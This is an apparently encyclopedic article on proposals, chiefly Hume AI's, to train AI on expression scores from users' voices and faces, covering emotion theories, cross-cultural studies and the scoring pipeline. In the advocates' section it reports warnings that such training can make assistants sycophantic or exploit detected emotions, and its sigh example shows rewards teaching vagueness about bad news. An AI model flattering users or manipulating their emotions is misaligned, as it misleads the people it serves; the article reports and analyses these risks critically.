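# Measuring emotion from voice and face to train AI for human well-being

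## What training AI on expressed emotion means

Training AI on expressed emotion means using how people sound and look as evidence of whether an AI system serves them well. Software records a user's voice or face, and a model gives the recording a number, called an expression score, for each label, such as amusement or frustration. Developers then adjust the AI system to raise the scores for desirable emotions. The proposal grew out of affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. Much of the public argument for it comes from Alan Cowen, a psychologist who left Google in 2021 to found Hume AI, a New York company that sells voice and emotion software to developers.

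### The advocates' case

In Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots' podcast interview *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022), Cowen said that an AI able to make decisions for people should understand whether those decisions are good or bad for them, and that "emotions are really what determine our well-being". In Emotion Researcher's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, he reasoned that if you ask people why they go to work or need money, their answers eventually come down to what brings them joy or satisfaction and what leaves them sad or angry. In *About*, Hume AI credits its namesake, the philosopher David Hume, with the view that emotions drive choice and well-being, and concludes that "algorithms should be guided by our emotions". That conclusion doesn't follow from Hume's view alone, because people might act in pursuit of feelings and still judge their lives by other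 things, such as whether they kept their promises.

Developers mostly steer AI systems using evidence other than expressed emotion, and advocates of training on emotion consider that evidence poor. When Hume AI (2024) announced its voice product, Cowen complained that current systems depend on "superficial human ratings and instructions, which are error-prone". He wanted AI that "learns directly from proxies of human happiness".

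The ratings he had in mind enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chat assistants. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher is preferred about 73% of the time. The assistant next produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm uses the scores as rewards to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rater, often a paid stranger, judges only from an impression of the answer, without knowing what happened to the person who needed it.

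Advocates of expression-based training would keep most of this procedure but take the score from the user's own reactions. The score would still depend on strangers' judgements, but of voices and faces rather than the assistant's answers. According to Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, the company trained its models on people's ratings of how intensely an expression conveyed each emotion.

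Critics also object to training AI to maximise engagement, measured by minutes spent, clicks and return visits. In *Hume AI*, Union Square Ventures, which led an early funding round for the company, asked whether algorithms could serve "our happiness and satisfaction as opposed to the engagement-driven methods" behind many applications. Engagement figures can make a person who scrolls for an hour and regrets it look satisfied. Investors have a financial interest in this argument, but people outside the industry make the same complaint. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how new information and unpredictable rewards together encourage people to check a product repeatedly and stay longer. This is a reason to distrust engagement as a measure of well-being, but it does not yet show that facial expressions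 are a reliable one. Cowen is less critical of the industry than his investors. On a Hume AI podcast, he said that technology companies do not simply maximise engagement at all costs, and he discussed adding self-reports and objective indicators of users' well-being.

In the 2022 interview, Cowen imagined a digital assistant that detects a user's frustration, changes its reply, and then updates its own neural network to make frustrating replies less likely. The frustration would be implicit feedback, given without anyone asking the user for a rating. Hume AI's FAQ gives the example of finding the expressions that predict students' performance and well-being, then training an AI tutor on them. For developers who only want to compare two versions of a product, the company suggests counting laughs and frustrated sighs alongside engagement and retention. It went further on its website, advertising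 that its own Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction", though it gave no figure there for how much happier anyone had become.

Cowen's fuller statements are more careful than the slogan. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*, he distinguished happiness, the experience of positive emotion in the moment, from well-being, which also includes how satisfied people are when they reflect on their lives. He wanted many measures, since nobody wants only awe or only funny videos, but for each one he would "measure it the best you can and then you optimize for it". On the podcast network TWiT, he also warned that a system trained on positive signals in the moment can turn sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. Axios' *Startup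 teaches AI to read emotions* (2023) raised the darker possibility of systems that exploit the emotions they detect.

### The signals and the terms

Prosody is the pitch, pace, rhythm, loudness and emphasis of speech, apart from the words. It can make "fine" sound like consent or like the start of an argument. A vocal burst is a brief sound without words, such as a laugh, sigh or gasp. Hume AI estimates that natural speech contains a few vocal bursts a minute and that scripted speech contains fewer.

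Researchers have long used the Facial Action Coding System, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, to break facial expressions down into individual visible movements called action units, such as a raised inner brow. Cowen told The Cognitive Revolution that coders need two weeks of full-time training, and that gaze direction and age bias their codes more than ordinary perceptions of emotion. He therefore prefers to ask many people what emotion they see or hear, then work out what in the face or voice led to their answers.

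Psychologists also disagree about how to describe emotions. One long-standing approach uses two scales, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Panic, for example, is unpleasant and activated, while boredom is unpleasant and calm. Hume AI considers two scales far too few and relies on semantic space theory, Cowen and Dacher Keltner's account of emotions as many blended categories, which is why its scores include labels like "doubt" and "awe".

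Any such measurement can be judged by its reliability, which is how consistent it is across raters or occasions, and its construct validity, which is how well it captures what it is named after. In 2022, Cowen gave an example of a measurement that has the first but lacks the second. He said people tend to perceive anyone in sunglasses as proud, so an algorithm that learns from their ratings will label sunglasses-wearers as proud too. Raters who share this habit agree with one another, which makes the measurement reliable, but it is a bad measure of pride because it responds to the sunglasses. His remedy is to run experiments in which Hume AI randomly assigns tasks and emotional material to participants, which weakens the link between who they are and what they express.

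### One sigh, followed to the end

The proposal depends on a chain:

recording → expression score → perceived emotion → felt emotion → well-being → reward

Suppose a tenant asks a voice assistant whether she can still reclaim her deposit, and she sighs when it correctly answers that the deadline passed last month.

The microphone has to record the sigh, and the software has to detect it. Hume AI acknowledged in its FAQ that its detector could miss vocal bursts that a person would hear. If it misses the sigh, the training data will contain a neutral reaction instead of the real one.

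Suppose a model scores a voice clip 0.6 for disappointment, 0.3 for tiredness and 0.2 for relief. Under Hume AI's definition, each score reflects how likely an average person would be to use that label. The scores are therefore predictions about listeners, and they would be wrong if, for example, most people who heard the clip would have called it relief.

Suppose the model is right and listeners would say "disappointment". The label then describes her perceived emotion, which is what observers attribute to her, and this can differ from her felt emotion, which is what she has. She may have sighed because she had just missed her bus, or because the matter was over and she could stop thinking about it. Cowen acknowledged this gap, saying that the label stands for what somebody would make of the expression in isolation and that another word may fit better in context. Hume AI likewise tells developers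 that its scores are "not a direct readout of what someone is experiencing". Psychologists had separated perceived from felt emotion before these products existed. In a review of research on faces and voices, Russell, Bachorowski and Fernandez Dols treat the sender's emotion and the receiver's response as separate topics, and argue that the receiver does more than decode a message.

Even if the answer that made her sigh really did disappoint her, it may have improved her well-being, meaning how well her life is going for her. Her evening is worse, but she saves the fee she would have paid a lawyer to pursue a hopeless claim.

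The last step is turning the measured emotion into a reward. If developers count disappointment against an answer, training makes whatever came before the sigh less likely, but the penalty doesn't show which part of the answer she minded. It might have been the long-winded delivery, which the assistant should learn to shorten, or the news itself, in which case the assistant learns to be vague about deadlines. Training can go wrong in this way even when every earlier measurement was accurate.

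Small losses of accuracy at each step also add up. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.8 with what listeners perceive, perceptions at 0.8 with feelings, and feelings at 0.8 with well-being, and that nothing else connects these quantities. The score then correlates with well-being at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and accounts for roughly a quarter of its variation. That might still be useful. Random errors, such as occasionally missing a sigh, mostly just increase the amount of data needed, because they average out over thousands of conversations. Systematic errors are worse because training reinforces whatever they favor. For example, people plausibly sigh at bad news whether or not they needed to hear it, so a score that counts sighs as negative would underrate responses that deliver necessary bad news.

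Cowen advises developers to skip the middle of the chain by connecting the model's outputs directly to a result they already measure, such as whether a driver is drowsy or how a patient scores on a depression screen, without interpreting individual expressions. Hume AI sold tools for this, and reported that a model with access to the voice classified the quality of customer-support calls with 2.8 times fewer errors than one using language alone. This approach removes two links from the chain and should be judged separately from claims about reading feelings. But its usefulness then depends entirely on which result developers choose. A call that meets a call centre's standards may not have left the caller better off. To find out whether the tenant was better off, somebody would have to ask her again in a month.

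### From users' well-being to tools for voice developers

Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the field's founding text, *Affective Computing*, in 1997. In 2009 she co-founded Affectiva, which analysed facial expressions and tones of voice, largely for advertisers. The Swedish company Smart Eye bought Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles. Contrary Research also lists Entropik, a market-research firm, and speech or emotion products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. University laboratories work on the problem too. Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming* describes a robot at Columbia University that predicts people's facial expressions and tries to copy them, and a sensor mask from South Korea that records expressions from the wearer's skin and voice. Most of these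 developers measure or imitate emotion but, unlike Hume AI, have not proposed training AI for people's well-being.

Cowen founded Hume AI in March 2021. The company described its early mission as AI that can "teach itself to improve our emotional well-being". It sold an expression-measurement API, which scored the expressions in audio, images or video sent by a developer's program. In March 2024 it raised $50 million and released a test version of EVI, which combined a language model with expression scores so that it could adjust its words and tone to the user's.

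Hume AI's emphasis changed in January 2026, when it named Andrew Ettinger, who came from the AI data supplier Appen, as its new chief executive. It also announced a non-exclusive licence of some of its technology to Google and Cowen's move there (Hume AI, 2026). The company still wrote of aligning AI with human well-being, but Ettinger expected more than $100 million of revenue that year from AI laboratories and other AI companies, which were buying voice data, evaluation and a reinforcement-learning "voice gym" for making speech models more realistic.

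Hume AI closed its first Expression Measurement API on 14 June 2026 and released a successor in October. In *Expression Measurement API*, the company suggests using the new version to label datasets, evaluate synthetic speech and route or monitor live calls. The company's blog shifted in a similar direction. Plushcap's *Hume Blog*, an outside index of its posts, lists "Voice AI for Social Anxiety Support" in May 2025 and "Voice Models Are Commoditizing. The Value Is Moving Up the Stack." in April 2026. By late 2026, Hume AI described itself as a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI.

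In November 2026, Hume AI added the Audio Decision API. A developer sends a recording with a question and a list of possible answers, and receives a probability for each answer. Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's posts, gives "Does the customer sound frustrated?" as an example, so developers could still use the API to get data for training on users' reactions. But that month Hume AI marketed it for predicting how a panel of listeners would rate a synthetic voice, although Cowen, the company's founder, had called human ratings superficial two and a half years earlier. The company trained the product partly on tens of millions of human judgements, and ranked it first in a comparison with models from Google, OpenAI and others.

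## How the emotion labels were derived

Before software can score a sigh for disappointment, someone has to include "disappointment" in its list of labels. A developer could take that list from one of psychology's three main models of emotion. One has about six named emotions, another has two scales, and the one Hume AI uses has dozens of overlapping categories.

### Basic emotions, core affect and semantic spaces

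The six names come from basic emotion theory. In 1962 the psychologist Silvan Tomkins proposed that people have a small, fixed set of emotions and that a single brain process drives each one, triggering changes in the face, voice and body together with the feeling. Tomkins inspired Paul Ekman, who tested six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in many countries and among an isolated people in New Guinea, and concluded that people everywhere recognise them. Scientific American reported that Ekman chose those six for practical reasons, as he wanted emotions with visible expressions, and shame and guilt don't have obvious ones.

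If Tomkins was right, each emotion should have its own recognisable signal, and a person's face, body and feelings should change together. Much of the early evidence came from experiments in which people looked at actors' expressions and picked an emotion from a short list. People from many cultures agreed more often than they would have by chance. But Russell, Bachorowski and Fernández-Dols (2003) pointed out in *Facial and Vocal Expressions of Emotion* that agreement falls when researchers offer more options. It falls further when participants use their own words, and it drops or disappears when the expressions are spontaneous. Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen also listed 65 facial patterns for anger alone, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each emotion has one signal.

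Fieldwork outside industrial societies raises similar doubts. Psych Safety's *Universality Reconsidered* describes studies of the Himba in Namibia, the Hadza in Tanzania and Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea. Participants rarely used the expected emotion words unprompted and instead sorted faces by behaviour or situation. Defenders of the theory reply that critics exaggerate its claims. According to the Paul Ekman Group, Darwin thought that only a specific set of expressions was universal.

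Russell's model of core affect describes emotions on two scales, valence and arousal, instead of by name. On this view, people may first see roughly how pleasant and how activated someone's state is, then use the situation to arrive at a word such as "fear". They should therefore confuse emotions that are close together on the two scales, and the studies that Russell and colleagues reviewed found that they do. Even two-year-olds' judgements of faces fit the scales. Listeners pick up arousal easily from voices but valence only weakly, so tone alone may not reliably distinguish pleased users from displeased ones.

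With only two scales, anger and fear end up in nearly the same place because both are unpleasant and activated. Russell has acknowledged that his model isn't rich enough to describe full emotional episodes, according to *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*. Researchers still use it, though. For the brain-imaging study *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, participants rated faces and phrases for valence and arousal, and the researchers used those ratings to place each one on a map.

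Semantic space theory began partly as an objection to how the two camps argued. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) wrote that the debate conflated three questions: how many kinds of emotion there are, whether they form separate clusters or shade into each other, and whether words like "awe" describe them better than general scales do. They concluded that there are many kinds, with gradients between them, and that words describe them better than general scales.

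Three theories of emotion make different predictions about how viewers will judge a face halfway between fear and surprise. If emotions are discrete, viewers should split, with some seeing fear and the rest surprise. If viewers see only core affect, the face's valence and arousal should be enough to predict which words they choose. Semantic space theory predicts that viewers will agree that the face is a blend, and that valence and arousal won't be enough to predict which blend.

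### Counting the dimensions

The semantic space method starts with a wide variety of examples, because researchers who show people only six kinds of facial expression can't discover others. To study faces, Cowen, Keltner and their colleagues collected photographs through hundreds of web searches for emotion words and situations, and added stills of people watching evocative films. They asked many people to rate each image on several dozen labels, and averaged the ratings.

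The result is a table with a row for each face and a column for each label. Many columns repeat each other. If every face that scores high on "love" also scores high on "romance", the two labels amount to one dimension. The researchers want to count the distinct patterns that two separate groups of raters both produce.

Call the American raters' table X and the Indian raters' table Y. A technique called principal preserved components analysis searches for a set of weights α, one for each label, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

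Cov(Xα, Yα)

Here Xα is a single score for each face, the weighted sum of its American ratings, and Yα is the same score from the Indian ratings. If α puts +1 on awe, −1 on surprise and zero on everything else, the score measures how much more awed than surprised a face looks. If the faces that score high with Americans also score high with Indians, the covariance is large, and raters in both countries distinguish awe from surprise. If Indian raters use the two words interchangeably, their scores are mostly noise and the covariance is close to zero. The procedure takes the strongest pattern, then the next strongest that adds something new, and so on. With six countries, it adds up the covariances for all 15 pairs.

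Some patterns will match across countries by chance. To guard against this, the researchers leave out one face, find the dimensions from all the others, score the missing face, and repeat this for every face. They count a dimension if the countries still agree on these scores. For their earliest study, Cowen and Keltner used a related method, canonical correlation analysis, which lets each group of raters have its own weights.

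In 2018, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and leading critic of basic emotion theory, and her colleagues recommended the more conventional rule of keeping a dimension only if its eigenvalue is greater than 1. The eigenvalue is the amount of variation a dimension accounts for, and an average label contributes 1. If people's ratings of awe are unrelated to their ratings of everything else, awe forms a dimension with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the rule discards it even if raters agree closely in their awe ratings. Cowen and Keltner rejected the rule for this reason.

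They had a point, but their own test has the opposite bias because it counts any distinction that replicates, however little of the variation it accounts for. More raters will make fainter distinctions detectable, and 34 labels can produce at most 34 dimensions. The 27 dimensions are therefore the distinctions that one group of raters could make with one list of words, and some of them may matter very little.

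Last, the researchers map the items so that similarly rated ones sit near each other, and check whether raters disagree more about those that fall between categories. In the group's 2024 study of faces, ratings were no more scattered halfway along a dimension than a quarter or three quarters of the way along. Viewers were seeing blends of emotions, as semantic space theory predicts, rather than disagreeing about which emotion a face showed.

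### Twenty-seven kinds of reported experience

Cowen and Keltner's *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017) is a study of the emotions people reported feeling, not of how they interpreted faces or voices. The 853 participants each watched a selection from a set of 2,185 short videos. Some marked which of 34 emotions each clip made them feel, while others rated their reactions on 14 general scales, including valence, arousal and safety.

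The researchers found 27 dimensions, with gradients such as one from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust. The 34 categories captured most of the information in the 14 scales, but the scales missed much of the information in the categories. This is good evidence that valence and arousal aren't enough to describe what people report, but weaker evidence that categories are more fundamental, since 34 labels can hold more information than 14 scales.

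Azari, Westlin and colleagues, from Barrett's group, later reanalysed the same data in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020). They first used a method designed to find topics in collections of documents, but it couldn't reliably reduce the 34 categories to fewer clusters. They then tried parallel analysis, which keeps a dimension only if it is larger than expected from random data, and found five dimensions. Other standard rules gave more dimensions or no reduction at all. They suggested that the data might have no unambiguous structure.

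The absence of clusters does little to undermine Cowen and Keltner's account, since they had already described the space as neither simply clustered nor uniform. The finding of five dimensions challenges their headline number more seriously. But parallel analysis, like the eigenvalue rule, tests how large a dimension is, not whether raters agree about it, so it could miss small distinctions that replicate.

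Azari and colleagues also reported that raters agreed on a single emotion for only 41.6% of the videos, whereas the original study had found significant agreement on at least one emotion for 75%. This comparison is misleading because they gave each video its top-rated label and then kept only the nine labels that came top often enough to analyse. They would have excluded a video that everybody found boring if few other videos were boring.

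In what may be their most informative result, a neural network given only the 14 scale ratings picked the right label out of those nine 47% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The general scales evidently contain much of the information in the emotion words, but far from all of it. *Dimensional space of human emotions* offers similar evidence from reactions to stories, reactions to videos, and experiences in daily life. In all three settings, valence and arousal accounted for most of the variation, and the emotions formed gradients rather than well-separated clusters.

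Both sides can be right about the numbers, because two broad dimensions can account for most of the variation while many smaller ones replicate. If a developer only wants to know whether users are pleased, the broad dimensions may do nearly as well as a list of 27 emotions. A tutoring program that has to tell confusion from disappointment needs the smaller ones.

### Sighs, laughs and tone of voice

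In 2019 Cowen, Keltner and colleagues applied the method to perceived emotion in voices. American listeners distinguished at least 24 meanings in vocal bursts, according to Hume AI's *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*. For prosody, researchers kept the words constant so that only the delivery differed. They used more than 2,000 speech samples from five cultures and found at least 12 meanings that listeners in the United States and India shared.

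The count of 24 for vocal bursts comes from listeners in one country, while the count of 12 for prosody includes only what listeners in two countries had in common, so the numbers don't show that vocal bursts convey twice as much as prosody. The single-country study of vocal bursts also couldn't show anything about universality. The Indian and American listeners in the prosody study all spoke English, so its 12 meanings may partly reflect a shared vocabulary.

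### Faces in six million videos

The group's largest study, published in *Nature* in 2021, moved from what people perceive in a recording to when people make each expression. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes the procedure. Raters watched short clips with one face highlighted and marked which of 28 expressions they saw. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these labels and focused on the 16 it predicted best. They then ran it on three million phone videos, while a separate network identified each video's subject, such as a wedding or a fireworks display.

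For each of 12 world regions, this produced a table of correlations between expressions and contexts, such as "awe" faces with fireworks and "triumph" faces with sport. The researchers then correlated the regions' tables with each other and found that about 70% of the associations were shared. Nearby regions had more in common. India shared 85% of the variance with the Middle East, 64% with the United States and 54% with Canada, according to Cosmos' *Do facial expressions transcend culture*.

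The second network could have labeled a video as a party partly because people in it were smiling, which would itself have created an association between smiles and parties. To check for this, the researchers took another three million videos and identified their contexts from titles and descriptions alone. The associations were still consistent across regions, though slightly weaker.

Barrett praised the study for using video and context but had several objections. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reported that the people who labelled the training clips were all English speakers in India. They chose from a list of emotion words such as "anger" rather than descriptions such as "scowl", so their beliefs about emotion influenced the labels. Barrett also noted that they saw each face in its surroundings.

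The experiment with titles and descriptions doesn't address that last objection. Suppose raters saw people shouting in a stadium and chose "triumph" because of the stadium. The network would learn to label a shouting face as triumphant, and would then detect triumph at sporting events in every country where fans shout. It would be true that fans everywhere shout at matches, but the label "triumph" would have come from the raters' knowledge of stadiums.

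The raters all came from India, but the researchers applied the same network to every region, so its measurements can be compared across regions. Similar measurements in Brazil and Indonesia are evidence that people there make similar faces in similar situations, but not that they would give those faces the names the Indian raters gave them. The network also couldn't identify an expression common in one region if the raters had no label for it. This probably makes expressions look more uniform across the world than they are.

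Other research gives some support to that possibility. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* compared a network trained on Swedish photographs with one trained on Japanese photographs. Each did well on its own set and worse on the other, apparently because they relied on different facial features. Photographs from different laboratories may also differ in ways unrelated to culture. The review *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* reports that people in East Asian cultures often recognise the standard Western expressions of fear, surprise, anger and disgust much less accurately. It adds that a broad smile, which Western viewers associate with competence, can suggest naivety or incompetence to Eastern viewers.

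Cowen conceded to Scientific American that the same sporting expression might go with a better or worse experience in different cultures. He told Cosmos that everyone in the videos had internet access, so globalisation might have spread the expressions. As evidence against that explanation, he noted that Western European patterns didn't dominate, and that the links between expressions and contexts in Indonesia and the Philippines were closest to the world average. He also cited Mayan sculptures from before contact with Europe, whose expressions match what modern Westerners expect in the scenes they depict. Keltner went further, telling Anwar, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the results supported Darwin's theory that expressing emotion in the face is universal.

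### What imitation controls for

Three years later, in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the group tried to remove the influence of surroundings and appearance. They showed 4,659 photographs of expressions to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants copied each expression in front of a webcam and rated what they thought the person in the photograph was feeling, choosing from 48 emotions and mental states and giving each choice an intensity up to 100. This produced 423,193 imitations. Another 7,957 people then rated imitations from their own country without seeing the original photographs.

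The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from an imitation, the average ratings that the expression received in each country. Using imitations removes some misleading cues. In Cowen's example, raters tend to see people in sunglasses as proud, but the strangers who imitate a man in sunglasses aren't wearing his sunglasses, so the network can't use them to predict pride. Because the researchers assigned photographs at random, it can't use age, gender or lighting either.

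The network also treated each label in each country as a separate output, 288 in all. It was given no information that "joy" in South Africa corresponded to "joy" in the United States, let alone to a word in Amharic. If two countries' labels matched, it was because people had used them for the same facial movements. This was an advance on the 2021 study, and the group had become more critical of the older approach. Brooks and colleagues, including Cowen, wrote that earlier networks had captured less than half of the variation in facial expression even in the culture that supplied their ratings.

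But imitation doesn't remove every influence of the original photographs. Participants who rated an expression while copying it could see the original, and their ratings went into the averages that the network was trained to predict. If people in sunglasses also tend to lift their chins, the network could still learn to associate a lifted chin with pride because of the sunglasses.

The study found 28 dimensions of facial expression that had a reliable meaning in at least one country, of which 21 had broadly similar meanings in all six. Twelve of these, including anger, boredom and joy, matched their direct translations in every country. Other meanings varied, such as that of the expression people in three countries associated with awkwardness, which suggested determination in Ethiopia and craving in Venezuela. The average across countries accounted for 63% of the variation in what the dimensions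 meant in each country. The other 37% reflects a mix of cultural differences, imperfect translation and sampling error, which the study couldn't separate. Hume AI's *Are emotional expressions universal* describes all 28 expressions as "shared worldwide", but the study found broadly similar meanings across the six countries for only 21.

The same article summarises a 2023 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that used imitation to study vocal bursts, such as laughs and sighs. More than 15,000 people in five countries took part. At least 21 kinds of vocal burst had shared meanings, and 79% of the emotional associations were preserved across cultures. The two studies differed in their countries as well as their material, so they don't establish that the meanings of vocal bursts are more consistent across cultures than those of facial expressions.

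All of these ratings depend on the words available to participants. The face study used English in three of its six countries. Participants also had to choose at least one of the 48 terms for each photograph, and couldn't answer "none of these" or give an answer outside the list. Because they could choose several terms, the list probably inflated agreement less than the old choice among six did. Russell and colleagues noted that people also agree when they read faces as social messages, such as "back off", or as clues to what someone is looking at. The behavioural ecology view, one of the rival traditions in Emotion Researcher's *Debate* (2015), puts such social uses at the centre of facial expression. A study that offers only terms for emotions and mental states can't test whether people would ordinarily describe a face in those terms.

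The samples were also uneven. Only 149 of the people who imitated faces came from Ethiopia, and 26 of them were women. Everyone needed a computer with a webcam, so Cowen's caveat about globalisation applies here too. Participants were copying a photograph on request, so their ratings describe perceived rather than felt emotion, although Brooks and colleagues wrote of what expressions mean "to the people making them".

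### From dimensions to product labels

Hume AI turned this research into software, but gave it more labels than the number of dimensions the studies had found. Hume AI's *About the Science* lists 48 outputs each for faces, prosody and vocal bursts. It describes the prosody outputs as 48 dimensions that people reliably distinguish, although the 2019 study found 12 that Americans and Indians shared. Listeners within a single country may well distinguish more than 12, but the cross-cultural evidence supports 12.

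Hume AI has since lengthened its list for voices to more than 600 tags, including speaking styles such as whispering and vocal qualities such as warmth. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer detailed lists. Its *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* argues that audio is abundant and that "the annotation schema is the asset". More labels can make a score easier to interpret, but they don't necessarily add information. For example, people in different countries used "satisfaction" and "contentment" for the same facial expression, so a developer who rewards an assistant separately for each may be rewarding it twice for the same expression.

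## How a recording becomes a set of emotion scores

Suppose a woman is talking to a voice assistant on her laptop with the camera on. It tells her something surprising, and she laughs and says "I can't believe it". A transcript would contain only those four words, which could express delight, frustration or amusement. Hume AI used the same sentence to explain its new face and voice models in a 6 October 2026 post reproduced by Releasebot. To recover what the transcript leaves out, software has to convert the sound of her voice and the image of her face into a score for each emotion label. Companies differ in the details, but the main steps are similar.

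### The voice clip

Speech software commonly stores 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, so a four-second clip is a list of 64,000 numbers. A small detection model first marks which stretches contain speech, so that later steps don't score background noise.

The software then divides the speech into pieces. According to Hume AI's *Speech prosody*, developers using the company's first API could get one set of scores per word, sentence, utterance or speaker's turn. The default was the utterance, a stretch of speech between pauses. The API didn't score the pauses, but it gave start and end times for each utterance, so a developer could work out how long the woman hesitated.

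Developers could instead choose fixed windows, for example four seconds long and starting one second apart. Overlapping windows track a changing voice more smoothly. But a one-second laugh would overlap four or five of them, so a developer who counted the windows scored as amused would count the same laugh several times.

The first API also depended on transcription. Hume AI warned that its models couldn't process a file further if the transcription service couldn't identify the language or the audio quality was too low. People calling from noisy streets could therefore be missing from a developer's data, even though the prosody model was supposed to measure how they spoke rather than what they said.

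Next, a neural network called a speech encoder converts the sound into lists of numbers that describe it. Self-supervised encoders get most of their training from unlabelled speech, which is plentiful, because training one from scratch on clips that people have rated for emotion would require many expensive ratings. A well-known example is wav2vec 2.0, which Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published in 2020.

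The first layers of wav2vec 2.0 turn the sound into one list of numbers, or vector, for every 20 milliseconds, so the four-second clip becomes about 200 vectors. During training, the software hides about half of them. A larger network uses the rest to work out what is missing, and for each gap it has to pick the true sound out of a line-up that also contains 100 decoys from elsewhere in the same recording. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

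−log [ exp(sim(c, q)/κ) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)/κ) ]

Here c is the network's output at the gap, q is the true sound, and the sum runs over every candidate q′, both the true sound and the decoys. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, and the constant κ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The loss is low when c is much more similar to the true sound than to the decoys. Because the decoys usually come from the same speaker and microphone, the network has to represent how speech changes from moment to moment, not just who is speaking.

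Baevski and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 on 53,000 hours of unlabelled speech. They then needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to build a system that got fewer than one word in ten wrong on a standard test of audiobook recordings. An emotion model can benefit in the same way, because it no longer has to learn what speech sounds like from its rated clips. It still has to learn everything about emotion from them, since nothing in the encoder's first training connects a falling pitch with the word "disappointment". The encoder's vectors also contain information about which words the speaker used, so a model built on them may base its emotion scores partly on the words.

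To score a whole utterance, software often averages its vectors into one. In the smaller version of wav2vec 2.0, that vector has 768 numbers. For each label, the output layer multiplies them by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a total, z. It then converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

If z is 0.4 for amusement, the score is about 0.60. With 48 labels, the layer repeats this calculation 48 times with different weights. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a clip can score 0.6 for amusement and 0.5 for surprise. This suits semantic space theory, in which expressions are often blends of emotions.

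Hume AI's first API had a separate model for vocal bursts, such as the woman's laugh before her words, because the company said they have different acoustic characteristics from speech. Developers could also get 67 plainer descriptions from a companion model, of which 30 were types of sound, such as "shriek", and 37 were spellings, such as "hmm". A developer could receive different amusement scores for the laugh and the sentence, and would have to decide how to combine them.

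### The video frame

A detector looks for faces in a video frame and draws a box around each one. The software crops the image to each box and passes the crop to an image encoder, which turns the pixels into a vector, much as the speech encoder does with sound. Output layers then turn the vector into scores.

Hume AI's *Facial expression* lists the first API's default settings. The API analysed three video frames a second, so an expression that lasted a fifth of a second could fall between two frames. It also ignored faces smaller than 60 pixels and discarded any detection with less than 99% confidence. The confidence threshold was meant to exclude things that weren't faces, though Hume AI acknowledged in its FAQ that the detector sometimes found faces in shadows or reflections. The threshold may also exclude real faces, such as when the woman turns away or covers her face. People plausibly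 do both more often when they are upset or embarrassed, in which case the missing frames would make users look calmer than they were.

Cropping removes most of the surroundings, so the model can't use them as evidence of emotion. The surroundings can still influence its scores if they were visible to the people who labelled the training images. Barrett raised this objection to the 2021 video study.

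The first API could return several kinds of score for the same face. In Hume AI's sample output, which uses illustrative numbers, a face gets 0.91 for "smile", 0.82 for action unit 12 (pulling up the corners of the lips), and 0.48 for "joy". Anyone can check the smile against the picture, but joy is an interpretation, so viewers who agree about the smile may disagree about the joy. A developer who only wants to know whether people smile at a joke can use the smile score alone.

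Hume AI also offered a version that worked from the positions of points on the face, so that developers could keep the image on the user's device. It was about 80% as accurate as the version that used images.

### From listeners' votes to training targets

An output layer's weights start out as arbitrary numbers. To improve them, developers need clips already labeled for emotion, and those labels usually come from raters.

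Suppose ten people listen to the woman's laugh and six of them hear amusement. The training target for amusement is then 0.6. *Mapping vocal emotion*, the supplement to a study of vocal bursts, describes the same kind of calculation, which keeps both proportions when 70% of raters call a sound "awe" and 30% call it "interest". If developers used the majority's answer instead, the laugh would have the same target as one that all ten listeners heard as amused.

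A common loss for comparing the model's prediction p with this target is

L = −[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]

If the model predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.98. If it predicts 0.3, the loss is 0.87. The loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the prediction is 0.6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in proportion to the prediction minus 0.6, so it lowers a prediction of 0.9 and raises a prediction of 0.3. The loss can't reach zero because no single prediction can match both the six listeners who heard amusement and the four who didn't.

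Ten listeners are a small sample. Even if exactly 60% of all listeners would hear amusement, another group of ten would split six to four only about a quarter of the time. These sampling errors do little harm when the training set contains many similar laughs, because they mostly cancel out. The method even works with one vote per clip. If the model trains on thousands of similar laughs, each with a single yes or no vote, and 60% of the votes are yes, its total loss is still lowest when it predicts 0.6.

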